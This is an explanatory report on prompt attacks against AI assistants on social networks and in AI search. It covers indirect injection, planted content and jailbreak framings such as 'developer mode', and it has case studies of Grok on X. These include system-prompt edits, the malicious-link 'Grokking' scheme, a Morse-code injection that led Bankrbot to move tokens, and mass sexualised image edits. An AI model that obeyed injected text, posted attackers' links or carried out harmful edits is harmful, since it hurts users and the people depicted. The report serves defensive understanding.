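# AI assistants in social networks and AI-powered search: how prompt attacks cause harm at scale

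## How assistants in social apps and AI search engines work, and how they are attacked

An AI assistant is a product built on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. This training lets it answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people had to visit a website to try such a model. Companies have since added assistants to products people already used. On the social network X, a user can tag Grok under a post and get a public reply. Meta AI is available in WhatsApp and Instagram. Google Search often shows a written summary above its list of links, and ChatGPT can search the web before it answers. AI search refers to products in which a model reads retrieved pages and writes an answer from them, usually with links to the sources.

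Much of the input to these assistants comes from web pages, posts, images and files made by people whom neither the company nor the user knows. These strangers therefore have some influence over the assistant's output. A prompt attack is any input written to make an assistant act against the interests of its user or its operator (the company that runs it). The results range from a silly reply to a stolen account. Because one assistant may serve a billion people, an attack that works once may work many times.

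### How many people use them

The companies often publish user figures, but these measure different things, and the largest includes people who never intended to use an AI product.

The largest figure is Google's. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), in *I/O 2026*, told the company's annual developer conference in May that AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of ordinary search results, had over 2.5 billion monthly active users. He said AI Mode, a conversational version of Search, had passed 1 billion in its first year. AI Overviews appear on some searches by default, so a person can be counted among the 2.5 billion without asking for a summary. Pichai did not define an active user, and the number presumably includes people who scrolled past the summary.

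At first, people had to choose to open AI Mode. In July, Google combined it with AI Overviews into what Pichai (2026) described in *Q2 2026 earnings call* as one seamless experience, so it is getting harder to separate people who chose an AI answer from those who simply received one. The two groups must overlap heavily anyway, so adding the figures together would count many people twice.

Shivani Mohan, a Google vice president, reported in *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S* (2026) that the average query in AI Mode is three times as long as a traditional one, and that more than one in six US searches now use voice or images. Voice and image searches require a multimodal model, which accepts images, audio or video as well as text. Any text in an image then becomes part of the model's input.

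The Gemini app is Google's chatbot, which people open deliberately. It had 900 million monthly users in May and 950 million in July. By late October it had passed 1 billion, as PPC Land (October 2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*.

OpenAI counts weekly users, a stricter measure than monthly users because it usually misses people who open ChatGPT only once a month. Its figure for September 2026 was 1.2 billion, but sources differ on what that covers. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users", which reads like a total for all its products. According to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), a live account of the same event, chief executive Sam Altman said that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT itself every week. The difference is probably small. ChatGPT made up most of the company's earlier total of 1 billion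 active users, announced at the end of July, which also included the programming tool Codex and a product called ChatGPT Work, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). More importantly for this report, none of these figures shows how many people asked something that triggered a web search, which is when text from strangers' pages is added to the conversation.

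The latest total for Meta AI dates from October 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that it had more than a billion monthly active users, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta Q3 ad revenue jumps 26 per cent as AI lifts engagement* (2025). In October 2026 he reported that daily interactions with the assistant had risen 60% after Meta rebuilt it, according to TheWrap, which also reported that people use Meta AI most in WhatsApp. Muse, a newer Meta agent that launched in September, already had 10 million users in the United States and Canada. Meta (2026) counted an average of 3.64 billion people a day on its apps in September, but many of them may never use the assistant.

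SpaceX, which has owned both Grok and X since February 2026, reported in its June 2026 share prospectus that the two services together had about 550 million monthly active users as of March 31. About 117 million of those had used Grok's AI features, up from 89 million three months earlier. SpaceX separates the groups by the source of their requests to its servers. Someone who only reads Grok's reply to another person is active on X and so counts toward the 550 million, but probably not toward the 117 million. The smaller number is therefore a poor measure of how many people see what Grok posts.

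Reach is the number of people who use a product or see its output. Exposure is the number who see the output of one attack, and it is usually far smaller. If an attacker corrupts the answer to a question that forty people ask in a month, the exposure is at most about forty, even on a product with a reach of 2.5 billion.

### One question through AI search

Suppose someone asks an AI search engine whether their town's outdoor pool opens on Sundays in winter. The general pattern described here draws on the loop that *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes for systems in which a model can use tools, such as a search engine. Products differ in the details, and companies change them often.

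The operator writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before each user's message. The operator might use it to ask for short answers and sources, and to rule out certain subjects. The model, or a smaller component that runs before it, then turns the user's question into search terms, perhaps the name of the town plus "pool winter opening hours".

The next step is retrieval, in which the system fetches pages, posts or files and places them, or extracts from them, in the model's input. A search index typically supplies a long list of candidates, and a ranking program picks the few to include. In the pool example, these might be the council's page, a swimming club's site and a forum thread from two years ago. The council controls only its own page, and anyone could have written in the thread.

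The system now combines the operator's instructions, the question and the three extracts into a single long text, with markers to show where each begins. The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. If the extracts do not answer the question, many systems let the model call for another search. The system adds the new results to the same text, and the model continues from there. Wang and colleagues draw this as a cycle in which the model generates a tool call, the tool runs, the result returns to the model's context, and the model decides the next step.

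Finally, the user sees a sentence or two about Sunday opening, with links to the pages cited as sources. The sentence beside a link may not match the page, the page itself may be wrong, and no one has checked with the pool. If the only extract that mentions Sundays is the old forum thread, the answer may well be out of date even without an attack.

### One tagged request in a public feed

On a social network, other users can supply the material an assistant reads and see the answer it gives. Suppose someone posts a photograph of a giant pumpkin on X and says it weighs 900 kilograms. Another user replies, tags Grok's account and asks whether that is plausible. The tagged reply serves as the query. In outline, the system gathers that reply, the post above it, the photograph and perhaps more of the thread, and it may search X or the web for relevant information. SpaceX advertises Grok's real-time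 access to X as a strength, saying it brings up-to-date knowledge and diverse viewpoints into the output. The model then writes a reply, which the system publishes under Grok's name.

The pumpkin's owner never asked the assistant anything. Their words and picture are in the model's input because someone else tagged the assistant, and all of the owner's followers may see the reply. One person could also do both, posting from one account and tagging from another. The person who asked about the pool, by contrast, got a private answer based on pages that a ranking program had selected. A WhatsApp group falls between these cases, since only the chat's members see the assistant's reply unless one of them forwards it.

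### Why instructions and data run together

Programmers of ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. If a visitor types a command into the surname field of a web form, a properly written program stores it as a surname and does not run it.

Language models have no equivalent partition. Wang and colleagues explain that everything an agent takes in shares one context, although the parts deserve different degrees of trust. Researchers generally treat the system prompt and the user's message as trusted, and tool results as untrusted. Markers divide the sections, and operators can try to stop outsiders from forging them, but their effect depends on a tendency the model learned in training, which no separate software enforces. The model can therefore mistake a sentence in a retrieved page for one from the operator if it looks enough like one.

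The model weighs its input using a mechanism called attention. To produce the next token, it gives each earlier token a score for relevance and converts the scores into weights. The weight on token *j* is exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*) divided by the sum of exp(*s<sub>k</sub>*) over every token *k* available to the model, where *s* is the score and exp is the exponential function. The weights add up to one, so a passage that attracts more weight leaves less for the rest of the input, including the operator's instructions. Wang and colleagues call this attention competition. If there are only two tokens, with scores of 2 and 1, their weights are about 0.73 and 0.27, and raising the second score to 3 swaps the weights. A real model repeats this calculation many times in parallel and in successive layers, so nobody can predict what it will do from one set of weights.

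Users often want a web page to affect what an assistant does, so telling the model to disregard anything in the page that resembles an instruction is not a complete defence. Someone may ask an assistant to follow the recipe on a page, or to book whichever of two trains the timetable shows arriving first. Wang and colleagues call these context-dependent tasks and point out that earlier tests of defences mostly left them out.

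As early as 2023, Greshake, Endres and colleagues likened a model that processes untrusted retrieved text to a computer that runs a stranger's code, in *Not what you've signed up for*.

### Direct attacks, hidden instructions and planted claims

In a direct prompt attack, the attacker is the person using the assistant. For example, a shoe shop might instruct its assistant to discuss only shoes, and a customer might still get it to write a poem about the moon by calling the poem a slogan for a new trainer. A direct attack that defeats a safety rule is called a jailbreak. Greshake and colleagues describe the usual approaches of the time as inventing a scenario in which the chatbot has no restrictions, or pretending to switch on a developer mode. They also cite earlier work by Perez and others showing that a typed prompt could divert a model from its assigned task or make it reveal its hidden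 instructions. In a private chat, only the attacker sees the result.

In indirect prompt injection, the attacker places instructions in content that the assistant will read, rather than typing them into the conversation. The instructions take effect when an unsuspecting user asks a question. As a harmless example, a blogger could add a line to a page about tulips, in white text on a white background, asking any AI that summarises the page to mention a pineapple. A reader who asked for a summary would get one about tulips that also mentioned a pineapple, with no visible reason why.

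Greshake and colleagues introduced the concept in February 2023. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. The team tried their attacks on code-completion tools, their own test applications, and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. In Microsoft's Edge browser, Bing Chat was available in a sidebar and could read the open page if the user allowed it. The team found that text on the page could steer the chatbot, even if the text was invisible to the user.

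Their paper also described how such text might reach a model. An attacker can put it on a website or in a social media post and wait for a search to retrieve it, using search engine optimisation (techniques for making a page rank higher) to improve the odds. If an assistant processes a user's inbox, the attacker can send the text directly by email. Attackers can also get users to enter a prompt themselves, for instance by hiding it in text that people copy from a website and paste into a chatbot. A short injection can direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and a multimodal model may follow instructions in an image.

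The possible consequences they identified included stolen personal data, scam sites recommended as trustworthy, slanted summaries and assistants that stop working. Their demonstrations showed that the attacks could succeed on real products of early 2023 but did not measure how often, and Microsoft has since replaced Bing Chat. Research on indirect injection has continued. Wang and colleagues collected 37 papers on prompt injection attacks up to October 2025 and classed the attacks in 20 of them as indirect and in 17 as direct. In 28 of the 37, the attacker had no access to the model's internal workings, which is also true of outsiders attacking Google or Meta. In 27, the attack tried to keep the injected text from being noticed.

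Planted content is false or self-serving material that someone publishes so that AI search will retrieve and repeat it. For example, a café owner sets up four websites under different names, each saying the café's scones are the best in the county. Hardly anyone else has written about scones there, so when a visitor asks an AI search engine where to go for them, it names the café and cites all four sites. The model has done its ordinary job of reading pages and reporting their contents. A filter that looks for hidden commands would not catch the attack, because the pages contain no instructions to the model.

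That makes planted content hard to tell apart from enthusiastic marketing or honest mistakes. Search chatbots were already mixing up trusted and untrusted sources in early 2023, and Greshake and colleagues mention a case in which chatbots cited one another's misinformation with no attacker involved. The categories can also overlap, since a single page can contain both planted claims for the model to repeat and a hidden instruction to prefer them over other sources.

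Insiders can also cause problems, because anyone who can edit an assistant's system prompt can change its answers to every user at once, as later happened with Grok on X.

### How one success spreads

In AI search, an attack spreads when many people ask the same question. If the system retrieves an attacker's page for one person's question about an airline's baggage rules, it will probably retrieve it again for the next person who asks. The attacker writes the page once, and it can keep working until its ranking falls, someone takes it down or the operator intervenes. People with other questions won't see the false information, and some who ask about baggage rules won't either, because sources and wording vary between answers.

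On a public feed, a single request may be enough for an attack to reach many people. Anyone who opens the thread can read the assistant's reply, and other users can repost it or share a screenshot. These copies remain even if the original is deleted. The audience depends on who is following the conversation and what the network's feed promotes, and it may include many people who have never asked an assistant a question.

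Some assistants also have permissions, which are actions they can take through connected systems, such as resetting a password or making a payment. If an attacker finds a request that makes the assistant act improperly on one account, the attacker can repeat it on other accounts and write a program to automate the attempts. The attack needs no audience, and the victims may not see any of the exchange. Greshake and colleagues also anticipated an attack that would spread without further effort from the attacker. An email assistant that reads an injected message and has permission to send mail could forward the injection to other people, whose own assistants might then do the same.

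## Grok on X: edited instructions and strangers' posts turned into public replies

Grok replies publicly on X, so other users can see its mistakes. Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok's overall risk "unacceptable" and noted that Grok's output on X can go viral.

In 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, owned Grok and X. Both the system prompt, which xAI writes, and other users' posts have led Grok to give harmful replies.

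### The edit of May 14, 2025

On May 14, 2025, people who asked Grok about everyday subjects began to get answers about South Africa. One user asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another asked about a wrestling match. Both received remarks about "white genocide", a false claim that white South Africans are the targets of an organised killing campaign, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) described how Grok gave a baseball podcast the player statistics it had requested, then brought up attacks on white farmers.

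Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, was the first to document the pattern, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). CNBC then got similar answers to its own questions, which ruled out fake screenshots. When users complained that a reply was off topic, Grok would apologise and then return to the subject of South Africa in the same conversation. An instruction in the system prompt would explain this, because it stays in place throughout the conversation and competes with the user's complaint.

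The replies about South Africa stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. Platformer reported that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it posted an explanation late on May 15. The company said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt for Grok's reply bot on X. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies. The company did not say who made the change or what happened to them.

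xAI's statement did not reproduce the added text either. Some users asked Grok about it and were told that its creators had instructed it to treat white genocide as real. CNBC asked whether Grok was programmed to promote the idea, and the answer was no. A language model can make up a plausible account of its own instructions, so neither answer is good evidence of what the prompt contained.

On May 15, Grok also cast doubt on the established figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust, on the grounds that numbers can be manipulated for political ends. xAI blamed the same unauthorised change. The Decoder thought this possible, because the altered prompt reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives. The timing counts slightly against that explanation, since the replies about South Africa had stopped the day before. By May 21, Grok was using mainstream academic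 sources to answer questions on both subjects.

### What control of the prompt can do

According to xAI, someone who already had access to Grok's prompt got around the company's review process and changed it. By that account, the change did not involve an outsider breaking into xAI's systems or a user tricking the model.

An edit to Grok's system prompt affects every thread at once, whereas an outsider has to get text into one thread at a time, and the model may not follow it. Anyone who stole the employee's login could have made the same edit.

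The prompt also contains safety rules. In its August risk management framework, xAI (2025) listed system prompts as a safeguard because it uses them to tell its models to refuse harmful requests. A person who can edit the prompt can therefore remove a protection as easily as add a political message.

In May, xAI blamed an employee for the second time in three months. In February, users had found a line in Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". According to Fortune (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said the line was added by a former OpenAI employee who had not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture". He said xAI reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved.

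Some observers doubted that these were accidents. The Decoder argued that the changes followed Musk's political line, and Musk had repeatedly promoted the white genocide claim. That is a reason for suspicion, but it does not show who ordered the May edit, and xAI's statement is the only evidence that the edit was "unauthorized".

A company can also change a model's answers without touching the prompt. In tests in April, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that xAI might have retrained the model or otherwise adjusted its output. Differences in the posts and pages that Grok retrieved might also explain the change. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about methods of control other than the prompt.

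### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

After the May incident, xAI made three promises, which Cheddar quoted. It would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub so that the public could review "every prompt change". It would also add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and set up a team to respond to incidents at any hour.

Less than two months later, xAI changed the instructions itself. Over the weekend of July 4, it told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. Musk had been unhappy with some of Grok's answers. When Grok wrote that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, he accused it of "parroting legacy media", according to NPR's *Elon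 Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*.

By Tuesday, July 8, Grok was calling itself MechaHitler, a name from a video game. In one widely viewed thread, it claimed to recognise a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account as hers and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods. It then made an antisemitic remark about the surname on the account. NPR found what appeared to be the source video on TikTok, posted in 2021, four years before the floods. The account Grok had tagged seemed to have nothing to do with the woman.

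Another user asked which historical figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem", meaning Jewish people, and Grok named Adolf Hitler. Neo-Nazi accounts joined in and goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. At 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, xAI switched off Grok's replies on X. Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

xAI apologised late that Friday and gave a detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quoted at length. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to code that ran before the model had brought back a set of old instructions and added them to the bot's input. The language model itself had not changed. The faulty update was live for 16 hours.

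To find the cause, xAI ran ablations, experiments that remove parts of a system to see which ones matter. The company blamed three of the restored instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone and context of the user's post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI said these instructions together led Grok to go along with earlier posts in a thread, even hateful ones, when it should have declined.

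If that is right, the July incident was partly an outside attack, in which hostile users exploited Grok because xAI's own instructions had made it easy to manipulate. Musk gave a similar explanation on July 9, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references appeared without any such prompting, so manipulation by users cannot explain the whole incident.

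The role of the "politically incorrect" line is also unclear. xAI removed it on the Tuesday, which suggests that the company suspected it at first, but xAI later blamed only the restored instructions. The timing supports that later explanation, since the line had been in place since the weekend and the worst posts came after the Monday-night update. But the two sets of instructions were active at the same time and may have reinforced each other. Outsiders cannot check this because xAI described its experiments without publishing the results.

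Later that week, xAI released a new model, Grok 4. It had no surname, so when asked for one, it searched the web and answered "MechaHitler", which it had found in a viral meme about Grok's earlier posts.

### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI did publish its prompts in 2025, which few of its competitors did. In a comparison that November, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, found that xAI regularly released the full system prompts for several Grok products, including the bot on X. Anthropic published the prompts for its Claude apps. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published nothing comparable for their most advanced systems.

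xAI had promised to show every change, however, and the text that mattered most in July was missing. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, pointed out that the line about offending politically correct people did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and Willison recommended a system that would publish each prompt automatically when it went live. xAI did publish its fix for Grok 4's surname problem a few days later, as Willison also recorded.

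The updates seem to have stopped around November 2025. In January 2026, when users were making sexualised images of women and children with Grok, the safety guidelines on GitHub were two months old, according to Briefly's *Grok assumes users seeking images of underage girls have "good intent"*, a summary of an Ars Technica report. In late May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, an automatically generated page that tracks the collection, listed the last change as six months old. xAI may have kept using every published prompt unchanged for half a year, but that seems unlikely because companies normally adjust such products all the time.

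Publishing Grok's instructions is mainly a way to catch problems, and someone still has to notice them and act. In February, users spotted the line protecting Musk and Trump, and xAI removed it. The "politically incorrect" line was also public in July, according to Czopek (2025) in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, but it stayed in place until after Grok had praised Hitler.

The promised review of edits is harder to judge because it happens inside the company. The July fault came from a code change, so a review of prompt edits alone could have missed it. xAI said it normally tests the complete bot, including its prompt and tools, before a release. Those tests either did not cover this update or missed the problem. Afterwards, xAI said it had added checks before release and better ways of observing the system.

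The monitoring did not work well in July either. The faulty update went live at about 11 p.m., and xAI noticed bad replies in the morning but did not switch the bot off until mid-afternoon. A round-the-clock team, which xAI had promised in May, should have been able to act sooner. In its August framework, xAI still cited Grok's presence on X as an example of good practice, saying that it watches public interactions and responds rapidly to risks.

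The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), for which seven experts graded nine companies, has since lowered xAI from a D to an F and found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. The grade covers far more than Grok's replies on X, and the panel had less information about xAI because it was one of four companies that did not return the institute's survey. A safety team is also different from staff who watch for bad posts, and it is still unclear whether the round-the-clock team exists.

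### Links hidden in adverts

Strangers can also use Grok while its instructions are working normally. On September 3, 2025, Nati Tal, head of research at the security company Guardio, described a scheme that used Grok to spread malicious links through adverts on X. Tal called it "Grokking".

X blocks links in the main part of certain promoted posts, which advertisers pay to show to more people, ForkLog reported. These posts may contain only text, images or video. The rule is meant to stop malvertising, the use of adverts to spread malicious software.

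The scammers promoted adult videos as bait and put the link in a small "From:" field below the video player. X apparently did not scan that field. The scammers then replied to the advert, tagged Grok and asked where the video came from. Grok read the field and posted the link in its answer in clickable form. ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X's Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* (2025), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, added that the question came from a second account.

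This got around X's ban on links in adverts, because the link that people clicked was in a reply. It also avoided whatever scanning X applied to the advert's main text, though Tal said that X did not scan for malicious links at all. According to Notebookcheck, Tal also said that X's systems treated the Grok account as trusted, so its posts escaped the scrutiny that an unknown account might receive. Tal is an outside researcher, and the scheme's success supports these conclusions but does not show exactly which checks X was running.

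Grok answered accurately, because the link was in the field that gave the video's source. The field contained no hidden instruction, so this was not indirect prompt injection in the usual sense. The scammers supplied both the link and the question, and used Grok's reply to move the link from a field where it had little effect to a post that people would see. To stop the scheme, X would have had to check the link itself, either in the advert or before Grok posted it.

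The links led through advertising networks to fake CAPTCHA pages, which imitate the tests that websites use to tell people from bots, and to software that steals information. The Hacker News reported that Guardio found hundreds of accounts doing this over a few days. Each account published hundreds or even thousands of similar posts over several days until X suspended it. Tal also argued that a link would gain a better reputation with search engines if Grok repeated it, which is plausible, but Tal gave no measurements.

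Tal estimated that the promoted posts received between 100,000 and more than 5 million impressions. Tal did not explain where the figures came from, but they were probably the view counts that X displays under posts. An impression means that X showed the post to someone, and the same person can account for several. Many people will also have scrolled past without opening the replies, where Grok's link was.

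Some coverage treated impressions as victims. The published evidence does not support the claim in *Cybercriminals 'Grok' Their Way Past X's Defenses to Spread Malware* (Gonzales, 2025) that the method had already exposed millions of people to malicious websites. Even if a post had 5 million impressions, fewer people would have seen Grok's reply, fewer still would have clicked the link, and even fewer would have had their computers infected. Guardio gave no figures for any of these groups. Paid advertising also brought in most of the audience, and Grok's reply gave them a working link.

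Tal reported the scheme to X. When a user later asked Grok where to report the problem, it gave a broken link.

### A Morse-code message that moved money

The advertising scheme relied on people clicking on what Grok posted, but in May 2026 another program read one of Grok's posts and sent money.

The program was Bankrbot, which belongs to the cryptocurrency service Bankr. Users tag the bot on X and tell it in ordinary language what to do, such as sending tokens (units of a digital currency) to someone. Bankr automatically creates a wallet, an account for holding tokens, for every X account that interacts with the bot, including Grok's. In March 2025 the two bots had created a token together in public posts, and within a month Grok's wallet had earned nearly a million dollars, according to *Grok's Million Dollar Moment is Loading*, an enthusiastic piece by the cryptocurrency writer mleejr.

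Bankr's developer, who uses the name 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls an X account also controls its wallet. For most people, control of the account works much like a password for the wallet. Grok's account is different because any user can get it to post by asking a question. If Bankrbot treated a Grok reply as an order from the wallet's owner, a stranger could give that order by getting Grok to write it.

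The wallet had limited rights until it received a Bankr Club Membership NFT, a unique digital token that works like a membership card. The NFT allowed it to make transfers and swaps that it could not make before, according to Blockport's *Morse Code Trick Causes $200K DRB Token Theft*. MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that carried a report of the incident, said the attacker had sent the NFT as a gift. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reported only that the attacker had identified one in the wallet beforehand. If it was a gift, an outsider increased Grok's permissions without approval from xAI or anyone else, because people can generally send tokens to a public wallet address without the owner's consent.

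The attacker then posted a message in Morse code on X, and Grok translated it into English in a public reply. The reply tagged Bankrbot and contained an instruction to send 3 billion DebtReliefBot (DRB) tokens to the attacker's wallet. Bankrbot treated the reply as a valid command and made the transfer on Base, a blockchain (a shared public record of transactions). It announced the transfer on May 4.

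The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, puts the tokens' value at about $150,000 to $200,000, while CryptoSlate put the lower end at $155,000. Even at $200,000, each token was worth less than a hundredth of a cent. The attacker soon sold the tokens, and the price fell briefly before recovering.

Morse code probably helped because a filter for payment commands is less likely to detect one written in dots and dashes, though nobody outside xAI knows whether Grok had such a filter. Decoding a message is otherwise an ordinary request, and Grok seems to have decoded this one correctly. The more serious failure came next, when Bankrbot moved a large sum because of a public post, with no limit or confirmation step that could stop it.

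According to 0xDeployer, a previous version of Bankrbot ignored all replies from Grok to prevent one language model from passing malicious instructions to another. When the developers rewrote the bot, they left that block out. Bankr has since added a stronger block and pointed users to existing settings, including one that stops Bankrbot from acting on replies on X.

0xDeployer said that 80% of the funds had been returned and that the remaining 20% would be discussed with DRB's community. Some reports described the unreturned part as an informal bug bounty, a reward for finding a security flaw. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* says that linked funds were "later returned or converted", which leaves the final loss uncertain. The recovery depended on the attacker's cooperation because no bank can reverse a blockchain transfer.

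The transfer is well documented because Base keeps a public record and Bankrbot announced the payment. Less is known about how the attack began, because the original message is gone. MEXC reported that the attacker later deleted the X account. CryptoSlate could not examine the message and relied on other people's posts about it. Some of those posts mentioned unusual formatting or tricks for joining pieces of text together, but no one can now check whether the attack needed them. It is also unclear whether the attacker asked Grok only for a translation or, as the AI Incident Database reports, also told it to pass the message on to Bankrbot.

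## Grok's image editing on X: harmful requests carried out in public

Around New Year 2026, many people got Grok to make sexualised images of strangers. Most of them seem simply to have asked, whereas the scammers and the cryptocurrency thief, who were far fewer, had to plan how to misuse it. Grok published the images on X, often directly below the original photograph.

### How a reply became a published image

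In late December 2025, Musk announced a feature that let X users edit images on the platform with one click, using Grok. Users could also reply to someone's photograph, tag Grok's account and describe the change they wanted. Grok then posted the edited image on X, according to NDTV Profit's *Musk’s X Probed By UK Over Grok’s Thousands Of Sexualised Images*. The photograph's owner did not have to agree. In January, a group of US attorneys general demanded that xAI let users control whether Grok could edit their content, according to the Oklahoma Attorney General. This demand suggests that X had offered no adequate way to refuse.

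xAI had warning of the problem about seven months before the one-click feature launched. In May 2025, 404 Media reported that Grok would publicly edit photos on X to remove women's clothes. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of the technologies behind such images, cites the article.

On December 31, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini and another that put a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, more than 14 times the 311,762 it had posted in the previous nine. The new feature and Musk's posts came within days of each other, so we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed to the increase.

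### Estimates of scale

The most widely quoted estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). The centre, a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation, took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok produced on X between December 29 and January 8. With the help of an AI classifier, it judged 12,995 of them (65%) to be photorealistic sexualised images of people. Of these, 101 appeared to show children, and researchers reviewed them by hand to confirm that the person was clearly under 18. Applied to all 4.6 million images, the sample implies that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

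With a random sample this large, chance could move the overall figure by only about 30,000 images either way, at 95% confidence. The estimate for children rests on far fewer images, so its range is proportionally wider, at roughly 19,000 to 28,000. The centre reported an F1 score of 95% for its classifier. This score falls when a classifier flags innocent images or misses sexualised ones. Classifier mistakes could matter more than chance, because a classifier with that score could overcount or undercount by up to about 10%, which would put the total between 2.7 and 3.3 million.

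The centre used a broad definition of "sexualised", which covered anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. Its researchers did not examine the prompts or the original photographs, so they could not tell how many of the people had consented, how many were already in swimwear and how many Grok had invented. Some later accounts left out these limitations. Dupré (2026), in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*, wrote of "millions of nonconsensual sexualized images". Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, described the 23,000 as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images. That figure is a central estimate, and not every picture of a child in swimwear meets the legal definition.

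The New York Times made its own, lower estimate. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images that Grok posted from January 1 to 7, then checked a selection by hand. They concluded that at least 41% of Grok's posts, or 1.8 million over nine days, were probably sexualised images of women. The centre's estimate is higher largely because it also counted men and children. It included almost 2 million images of women, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, so the two estimates for women nearly agree.

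Paul Bouchaud of the research group AI Forensics analyzed 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok from an earlier period, December 25 to January 1. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reported that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. Bouchaud found that 2% seemed to be 18 or younger, while the centre's figure for children was 0.5%. But his category included 18-year-olds, and the ages were estimates from Google's Gemini model.

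There is less evidence about consent. Nana Nwachukwu, a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin, collected about 500 exchanges between X users and Grok. According to the Czech broadcaster ČT24's *Britský regulátor kvůli sexualizovaným fotkám vyšetřuje síť X*, nearly three-quarters were requests for images of real women or minors with clothing removed or added, and the context indicated that the women had not agreed. The collection was small, but unlike the larger counts, it recorded what people had asked for.

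None of these studies measured how many people saw the images. Many of the images were replies in threads that few people read, while others involved celebrities and may have had very large audiences.

### The restrictions

X first limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying users, on January 8 or 9 depending on the source. The number of images fell sharply, but subscribers could still use Grok to undress people in images, and The Star's *Elon Musk's Grok generated 3 million sexualised images in just 11 days* (2026) reported that people without a subscription could too. Grok's separate app and website remained free. The British prime minister's spokesman said X had turned the creation of unlawful images into "a premium service".

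On January 14, X said it had taken technical measures to stop Grok's account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis on X but still produced some other close-fitting outfits. Grok's app and website continued to make sexual content in private.

Later tests suggest that the controls remained weak. In early February, Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects did not consent (NDTV, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the Grok platform. In September, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported that Grok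 was still generating banned content (Hutchinson, *X continues to host CSAM content*, 2026). Shortly before Virginia sued in November, its investigators used a test account and found that Grok would still sexualise ordinary photographs of real people without asking about consent (Fox 5 DC, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*).

### Whether it was an attack

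Musk first laughed at the images, Dupré wrote, and on January 3 warned that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as people who uploaded it. xAI answered reporters with an automated message dismissing the reports as lies from the traditional media, according to El Diario de Sonora's *Grok bajo fuego* (2026). News outlets also quoted a post from Grok's account that said there had been "lapses in safeguards". Like Grok's answers about its own prompt in 2025, the post is poor evidence of what the company had found.

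Musk also said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". This does not necessarily conflict with the centre's findings, because many of its examples were of children in bikinis.

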